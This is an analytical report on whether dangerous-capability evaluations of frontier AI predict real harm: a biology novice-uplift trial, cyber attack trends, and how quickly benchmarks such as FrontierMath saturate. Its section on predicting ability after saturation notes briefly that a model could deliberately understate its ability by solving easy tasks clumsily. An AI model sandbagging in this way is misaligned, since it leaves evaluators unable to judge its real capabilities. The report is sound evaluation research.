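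A government would need the developer's cooperation for either arrangement unless it had the legal power to demand access. AISI has no such power and relies on the companies' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. A developer could therefore withhold its model from the test it most expected to cause a delay.

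## Whether success above expert level predicts real harm

The result of a hard test is useful only if it helps predict what people could do with the model. Developers infer danger from a high score and safety from a low one, but either inference can be wrong. A model might outscore every virologist on a written test without helping anyone grow a virus, and a model that fails the hardest cyber range might still break into a company that never installs updates.

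### The Active Site trial

The best evidence on whether high scores mean danger comes from a trial that Active Site, a research organization in Massachusetts, ran from June to August 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block hazardous answers.

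Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. Together, these tasks model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site told participants what to achieve but not how, and let them try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had submitted them.

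The main measure was whether a participant completed the three middle tasks. Four people with models did (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). Models seemed to help more with growing cells, where 68.8% of people with them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. That difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with models also tended to get further through the procedures, and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that Active Site tracked.

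So few people finished that the trial is imprecise. Active Site had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates it saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Models may therefore have given no help or quite a lot, but probably not the fivefold increase that Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example of one large enough to be a safety concern.

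This estimate is for an average novice, and an attacker may be more capable or more determined. Active Site checked whether models helped some people more than others, such as those with better reasoning scores or more experience using models. It found no clear difference, but it could check this only for growing cells, because there were too few successes on other tasks.

### Why novices gained so little

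The participants could use o3 and Gemini 2.5, which had outscored most virologists on SecureBio's test. Novices can get much of that knowledge from models when the whole task is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices scored 27.7% on the virology test with models and 5.1% with only the internet. The virologists had averaged 22.1%, so a novice with a model could outscore a typical specialist on the test. Across all the tests in that study, models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two studies, suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

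One reason success on a test may not predict real harm is that the expert who wrote the question has already done part of the work. The question describes the experiment in technical terms and includes the relevant details, often with an image. A novice at the bench has to notice what matters and describe it to the model. About 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching, and participants with and without models both named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

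Novices are also bad at noticing when a model is wrong, and even o3 missed more than half the questions on the virology test. Suppose a project depends on three decisions, and a model gives good advice on each one 60% of the time. A novice who follows all of it will get all three right about 22% of the time. An expert who catches half of the model's mistakes will get all three right about 51% of the time. If the model were right 95% of the time, even the novice would succeed about 86% of the time.

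A model's error rate on ordinary laboratory problems may predict what novices can do with its help better than the hardest question it can answer. In November 2026, OpenAI released BioBasicsBench, a test that comes closer to measuring this, with 100 routine tasks that involve interpreting raw laboratory data.

### What the transcripts showed

Researchers from SecureBio and RAND, a policy research organization, checked the trial's records to find out how often the models had given bad advice. Their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), focuses on a part of the DNA task that needs no laboratory skill. Before starting lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and a suitable method for joining them.

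Of the 60 people with models who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them assembled the DNA, which made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle. But many had requested several pieces, only some of which were right, and according to their notebooks, they often used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded in the laboratory. The 12 successes are 41% of those 29, compared with 21% of the original 56.

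Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly written prompts. If everyone who requested materials had made the right choices and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 people would have assembled the DNA instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Even among the 29 who chose correctly, 17 failed, and few participants in the trial managed to produce the virus. The figures also cover only the people with models, so they don't show how much better those people would have done than the internet group.

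The reanalysis is a good reason not to apply the trial's result to current models. But it shows only that the advice has improved. A new trial would be needed to test whether better advice leads to more finished experiments.

### The distance between a score and a risk

*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews what biosecurity tests measure and focuses mostly on how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. It also covers trials with human participants, the screening of DNA orders and developers' safety policies. Stephen Turner is a data scientist at the University of Virginia with about 15 years in and around biodefense.

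The gap between test success and real harm is large because a test measures only part of what determines risk. Risk also depends on how many people want to cause harm, whether they can get materials and equipment, and whether anyone stops them. Even the Active Site trial left out most of these factors, since it supplied the laboratory and materials. If a model doubles the share of would-be attackers who can do the laboratory work, the expected number of successful attacks also doubles, other things being equal. But the test score can't show whether that means an increase from one attack per century to two or from one per year to two.

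RAND's *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) finds that many biology test tasks are no longer informative and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks "theorized to be relevant to real-world risks". That relevance is still a theory, although it may well be right.

### How much protection inexperience gives

The dispute about whether biology scores predict harm centers on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people rarely write down. If novices can't do the laboratory work, a model's knowledge is of little use to them. Writing for SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the need for tacit knowledge is a weak protection. They say the term groups together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn.

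| Skill | Time to learn, as Jia and colleagues estimate it |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as sterile work | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognizing common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the expert judgment at the bottom of the table is a real barrier for novices, but they argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic skills. Many people have these skills. US institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and about 7,500 students enter an international competition in biological engineering each year.

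Opponents think complex protocols depend on unwritten tricks that a novice can't learn from text, and some of them saw the Active Site result as confirmation. Jia and colleagues' examples don't fully answer this objection, because most students have teachers and classmates to correct them, which a lone attacker would lack.

The trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the people without models learned to grow human cells, although Active Site had expected this to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and judging cells by eye. Five people in that group completed all three main tasks in eight weeks without a teacher. But more than 90% of each group did not complete all three, and the tasks were separate and some were simplified.

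If Jia and colleagues are right, written tests predict harm better than the Active Site trial suggests. Many people would already have the manual skills and lack only the judgment that takes years to acquire. The hardest troubleshooting questions are meant to measure that judgment. Biology graduates would then be a greater concern than complete beginners, but the trial largely excluded anyone with laboratory experience.

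### Attacks that are faster and cheaper

In cybersecurity, evaluators can compare test results with real attacks. The NCSC reported on 24 November 2026 a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, explains that attackers are using software built for authorized security testing, together with cheap open models or access from illegal resellers. This software is faster and searches more thoroughly than people working without it, and it costs little to run at scale.

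But the NCSC found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect. This fits the NCSC's expectation in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI will make hostile groups faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

Tests above expert level measure the discovery of unknown flaws, which has so far been more visible in repairs than in attacks. On 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. This is compatible with the NCSC's later report if attackers are mostly using old weaknesses that their victims never fixed.

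Harm may come from abilities well below the hardest level in a graded set of tests. An attacker who can log in with a leaked password has no reason to search for unknown flaws. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that when several leading models reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. A low score on a hard test therefore gives little reassurance to poorly protected organizations.

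Most attackers may also not yet have models that can pass the hardest tests. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that open models trail the leading ones by four to six months, and that the NCSC expects open models to match the Astra models' cyber abilities during 2027. Counting from GPT-6.2 Astra's release in November, they would catch up between March and May.

Incident reports from 2027 could help distinguish between these explanations. If open models can find unknown flaws cheaply and attackers still rely on old ones, the hardest tests measure an ability that most attackers don't need. If attacks through unknown flaws rise soon after open models pass those tests, the tests will have given several months' warning. But the records will be incomplete, because victims can report only the attacks they notice, and attacks by skilled groups using unknown flaws are the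 hardest to notice.

The NCSC infers from the Astra models' success on Zero Energy, which had no human defenders, that the latest models could possibly, "perhaps likely", compromise some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet basic standards. It doesn't treat the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. The warning is useful, but an easier range might have supported it just as well.

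### Evidence that would show a test predicts harm

If a test predicts harm, people should be able to do more of the harmful work with a high-scoring model than with a low-scoring one. Researchers can check this by randomly giving participants one of two models for the same task, as METR did in a pilot with a research task. Active Site could repeat its trial with three groups: one with a mid-2025 model, one with a current model, and one with only the internet.

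The new trial would have to be larger or use a finer measure. It would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6%. Comparing how many steps people complete would probably require fewer participants.

The Critical biology threshold needs a different trial, in which experts attempt harmless projects that they can rarely finish alone. No such trial appears to be public. The projects would be proxy tasks, so someone would also have to show that success on them predicts success on other work. Vaccaro and colleagues propose describing tasks along several dimensions and checking whether performance on a proxy predicts performance on similar tasks. As an example, they count a prediction as strong enough if it explains more than 25% of the variation in results. That could leave almost three-quarters unexplained, which seems too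 much for a decision about releasing a model.

In cybersecurity, organizations could authorize models with different test scores to attack their live networks while their usual defenders respond. The British government has already used leading models to look for weaknesses in its own systems. Martin reports that the project, called DROMOS, began as a four-week pilot and found hundreds of potential security issues, some critical. Authorized attacks would also show how many such issues a model can exploit to break in.

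| Threat | Evidence that a test predicts it | Whether anyone can gather it safely |
|---|---|---|
| Common cyberattacks | Attacks increase after cheap models pass the test | Yes, from incident reports |
| Attacks through unknown software flaws | Higher-scoring models break into more of the organizations that agree to take part | Mostly, if testers contain the attacks and report the flaws |
| Attacks on power or water systems | Higher-scoring models gain control of isolated equipment more often | In part, since isolated equipment can't show the wider damage |
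| A novice making a known biological threat | Novices with higher-scoring models complete more of the harmless equivalent | In part, since nobody can test the real agent or its release |
| An expert inventing a new biological threat | Experts with higher-scoring models produce more designs that work | Only for harmless designs |

Nobody can safely test whether a design for a new biological threat would work and spread among people, though that is the evidence that matters most. Specialists' opinions of a model's ideas can't replace it. An absence of attacks wouldn't show that the risk is low either, because three years without one would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of one per year.

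## Whether new tests can be built as fast as models pass them

Even a test that predicts harm well can't help rule out a dangerous capability once the leading models pass it. Building a hard test takes months, and models improve in that time, so testers have to design it for models that don't exist yet. Axios cites a warning from Stanford University's annual AI Index that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate within months.

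### FrontierMath Tier 4

The best-documented example is FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI released its first three tiers in November 2024 and added a harder fourth tier on 11 July 2025. According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, most Tier 4 contributors were professors and postdocs. Each did a few weeks of research in their own field and turned the result into a question that a program could grade. At three weeks each, the 50 problems would have taken about three years of work in total, though the contributors worked in parallel.

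When FrontierMath Tier 4 launched, the best model scored about 5%, and Epoch AI wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. GPT-5 Pro then scored 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 19%, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. On a corrected version of the test released in June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0%. In September, OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, equivalent to solving 40 of the 41 private problems.

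Astra also solved the only Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The problem's author, Jay Pantone, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own. Tier 4 lasted 14 months and probably took less than eight months to build.

The scores exaggerate how fast models improved, partly because the original test was faulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Of the original 50 Tier 4 problems, Epoch fixed 12 and removed seven, 38% in total. If GPT-5.4 Pro failed all of these faulty problems, its original score of 38% means it solved about 61% of the sound ones. Epoch also gave models ten times as many tokens from November 2025.

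This misled forecasters too. Before the correction, Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31* gave a 4% chance that any model would reach 90% by the end of 2026. A score of 90% may have been impossible on the uncorrected problems, so the forecast may not have underestimated AI progress as seriously as it seems.

Epoch found the errors by having GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 flag suspicious problems, which mathematicians then reviewed. The corrected test was close to saturation within three months. So Epoch had a reliable answer key only near the end of the test's useful life, partly because it used strong models to find the mistakes. Biology testers could audit their tests the same way, and should probably expect at least as many errors, since they often rely on specialists' consensus where mathematicians can use a proof.

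### Shorter lives in cybersecurity

ExploitBench came out in May 2026, and Astra had a perfect score by early September. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and both Astra models beat it immediately, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*. David Slater of Armadin told Axios that his company's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with additional training and help from human experts. Armadin sells automated attack testing, so it benefits from this claim, but the public results also suggest that models pass new tests quickly.

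Some newer tests are still hard enough to measure further progress. Irregular released a cyber test, apparently FrontierCyber, in late June 2026, and in September Astra failed more than half of the test's challenges.

A test can be useful even if models soon pass it. The Astra models' success on Zero Energy showed that they had a dangerous ability, though the test was never able to rule anything out for them. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in frontier AI changes the risks for all organizations.

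A test that leading models have saturated can also remain useful for weaker ones. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's estimate that open models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities by four to seven months, down from six to ten. Testers can therefore keep using each cyber test on open models for a few months after closed models saturate it. Testing open models before release matters because a developer can't take a model back once people have downloaded it.

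### How far ahead testers have to aim

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates how quickly the cyber time horizon is growing. In November 2025, AISI put the doubling time at eight months. In February 2026, it estimated that the horizon at an 80% success rate had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any single model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, but AISI said it was unclear whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

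AISI doesn't appear to have published a newer doubling time, and its tasks may no longer be long enough to measure one. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt.

Other estimates are similar. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, from a Lyptus Research study that involved ten security professionals. METR's November 2026 figure for software tasks was about 3.6 months.

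If the horizon doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(5/D) during the five months it takes to build a test. Suppose a test stops being hard when the horizon reaches the length of its tasks, and the tester wants those tasks to be four times as long as the horizon on the day the test opens.

| Doubling time | Growth in the horizon during the build | Task length to aim for, compared with the horizon when building starts | Useful life if the tester aims for only four times that horizon |
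|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.5 times | 6.2 times | 11 months |
| 4.7 months | 2.1 times | 8.4 times | 4.4 months |
| 3.6 months | 2.6 times | 10.5 times | 2.2 months |

To keep a test hard for a full year after a five-month build, the tester has to allow for 17 months of growth. The tasks would need to be 4.4 times as long as the starting horizon at the slowest rate in the table, and 26 times as long at the fastest. At the fastest rate, if models can already finish a week's work, each task would have to take a person about half a year. Timing people on such tasks would be far more expensive than the 32-hour attempts that evaluators already struggle to afford.

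The calculation ignores that models improve in jumps and that a task can be hard without being long. It also assumes that long tasks can be built as quickly as short ones. But it shows that testers can no longer set the difficulty by looking at current models.

Testers can keep up with models even when a test takes longer to build than it stays useful, as long as they build several at once. If each test is useful for 2.2 months and takes five months to build, three teams with staggered schedules could always have a hard test available. They would need three times as many experts, who are already paid the most for the hardest tasks, and they would have to predict difficulty well enough that each test is at the right level when it is first used.

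### The forecast for mid-2027

In early 2026, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity doubted that this would be enough. The researcher forecast that if progress continued at the same rate, by mid-2027 no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities in frontier models.

Much of this has already happened for OpenAI's leading models, with about seven months to go. OpenAI treats them as High in biology and self-improvement, and as Critical in cybersecurity.

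If a model has a dangerous capability, no accurate test can rule it out, however new the test is, so these cases don't show that test builders were too slow. The researcher similarly said that correct measurements will stop being reassuring once models are dangerous enough.

The Critical biology threshold is a better check on the forecast, because OpenAI has not said that any model meets it. OpenAI's test on predicting the effects of mutations could disprove the forecast if models still do badly on it in mid-2027 and the skill it measures is necessary for designing a new threat.

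### Predicting performance on harder tasks

Testers might need fewer new tests if they could learn more from the old ones. Two models may solve the same task in very different ways, which a pass mark doesn't record. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, examines whether transcripts of solved tasks can predict how a model will do on harder ones.

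The researchers simulated saturation using past results. They used the models from one half-year as references and tried to predict the ability of models released in the next. A task counted as saturated if the three strongest reference models all solved it. They based their predictions only on successful transcripts from saturated tasks, and measured each new model's actual ability on the harder tasks.

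The best method had a judge model compare pairs of transcripts for signs of greater ability. The researchers then used reference models of known ability to convert these comparisons into a predicted ability for each new model. Across 16 new models in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity, the average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 from assuming that each new model was as able as the average reference model.

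This is a 5.3-fold reduction in squared error, but the typical error fell by a factor of only about 2.3. The baseline is also easy to beat, since new models are usually better than the previous average. Extrapolating the recent trend would be a harder baseline to beat. Still, the judge's predictions did not get noticeably worse for models far above the strongest reference model, where testers would need them most.

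The method failed badly for the first reasoning models, in early 2025. In mathematics, the average squared error was 6.20 for five reasoning models, compared with 0.24 for three other models released in the same period. The judge underestimated the reasoning models, which is the more dangerous error in a test meant to rule out a dangerous capability. The researchers discovered the failure because they could check the predictions against harder tasks, and a tester who had run out of such tasks would have missed it.

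Future models could cause similar errors if they work differently. OpenAI reports that Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps than its predecessor. In cybersecurity, hiding the models' reasoning from the judge raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.75, and many developers don't release that reasoning. A model could also deliberately understate its ability by solving the easy tasks clumsily.

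The researchers tried the method on two sets of hacking challenges, CyBench and InterCode, which test skills that attackers use, but not on hazardous biology.

### Grading quality and cost

Dong and colleagues keep the old tasks but change the scoring. For a task that produces a quantity, such as a speedup, a valid solution scores

s = min(3, max(0, log(J/J₀) ÷ log(J₁/J₀)))

Here J is the model's result, J₀ is a baseline and J₁ is a strong reference result, usually a human's. An invalid solution scores zero. If the baseline is the original program and the reference solution runs twice as fast, a model that also doubles the speed scores 1. A fourfold speedup scores 2, and an eightfold or greater speedup scores 3.

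Raising the pass mark doesn't work as well. Requiring a model to match the contest winner separated newer models somewhat better on the programming contests that Dong and colleagues studied. But 89% of the older models then scored zero on every task, so a tester could no longer measure progress from the older models to the newer ones.

Dong and colleagues also reran 13 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied when scored by pass or fail. On one task about optimizing an investment portfolio, all three always passed, but Opus 5's median speedup was 10.9 times, compared with 1.3 times for the other two. With only three attempts per task, these results are better evidence of differences on particular tasks than of which model is best overall.

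Most tests don't produce such a number. Only 18 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks do, and Dong and colleagues found no such tasks in samples from three other tests. They also recommend reporting cost separately. Six agents that tied on Terminal-Bench differed by a factor of 7.3 in the tokens they used. But cost partly reflects a developer's prices and how much a model writes, so a cheaper run doesn't always show greater ability.

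Dong and colleagues did not try their scoring on hazardous tasks. AISI's times and costs for Zero Energy are a similar measure and could help a developer decide how urgently it needs stronger safeguards. But if a model has already passed, a finer score can't rule out the capability and can only show how well or how cheaply the model uses it.

### Tests that renew themselves

Some tests get new tasks without anyone having to write them. Researchers keep disclosing software flaws, so OpenAI could rebuild its newer version of ExploitBench every quarter from the latest flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine.

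The 20 flaws in the current version give only a rough measurement. If a model either can or can't exploit each one, a score of 39% could be off by about 20 percentage points in either direction. Halving that error would require 80 flaws, which would take a year to collect at the same rate, and by then new models might have trained on the oldest ones. Testers could add flaws from other browsers and operating systems, but the score would then measure a broader skill.

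New flaws keep a model from relying on memory, but they don't become harder to exploit as models improve. A model that can exploit almost any flaw in the engine will score near the maximum every quarter, which would saturate the test even though every task was new.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a successor to Tier 4 that uses existing unsolved problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 posed by Paul Erdős. Others had already translated 50 of them into the language of the proof checker Lean, and AI translated the rest. Astra solved two (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem, and the other four models solved none. Additional attempts, some with larger budgets, brought Astra's total to five. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

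The low score partly reflects the work of writing a proof that Lean can check. For a different Erdős problem, an 18-page proof became 1.2 million lines of code. A model might therefore find a solution and still fail. As people publish solutions, Epoch plans to leave out problems solved before a model's training ended and compare models on the rest. This keeps the comparison fair, but each published solution leaves fewer problems for testing later models.

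Biology laboratories also produce new results all the time, and testers can use them until they are published. For Bio-Probe, OpenAI got an average of three unpublished results from each academic. At that rate, a new test of 100 results every quarter would need about 33 academics per test. Nobody would have to write harder questions as models improved, because the experiments determine the answers. But even an ideal forecaster could not predict some results, so if scores stopped rising, testers would have trouble telling whether models had stopped improving or had reached the limit of what anyone could predict.
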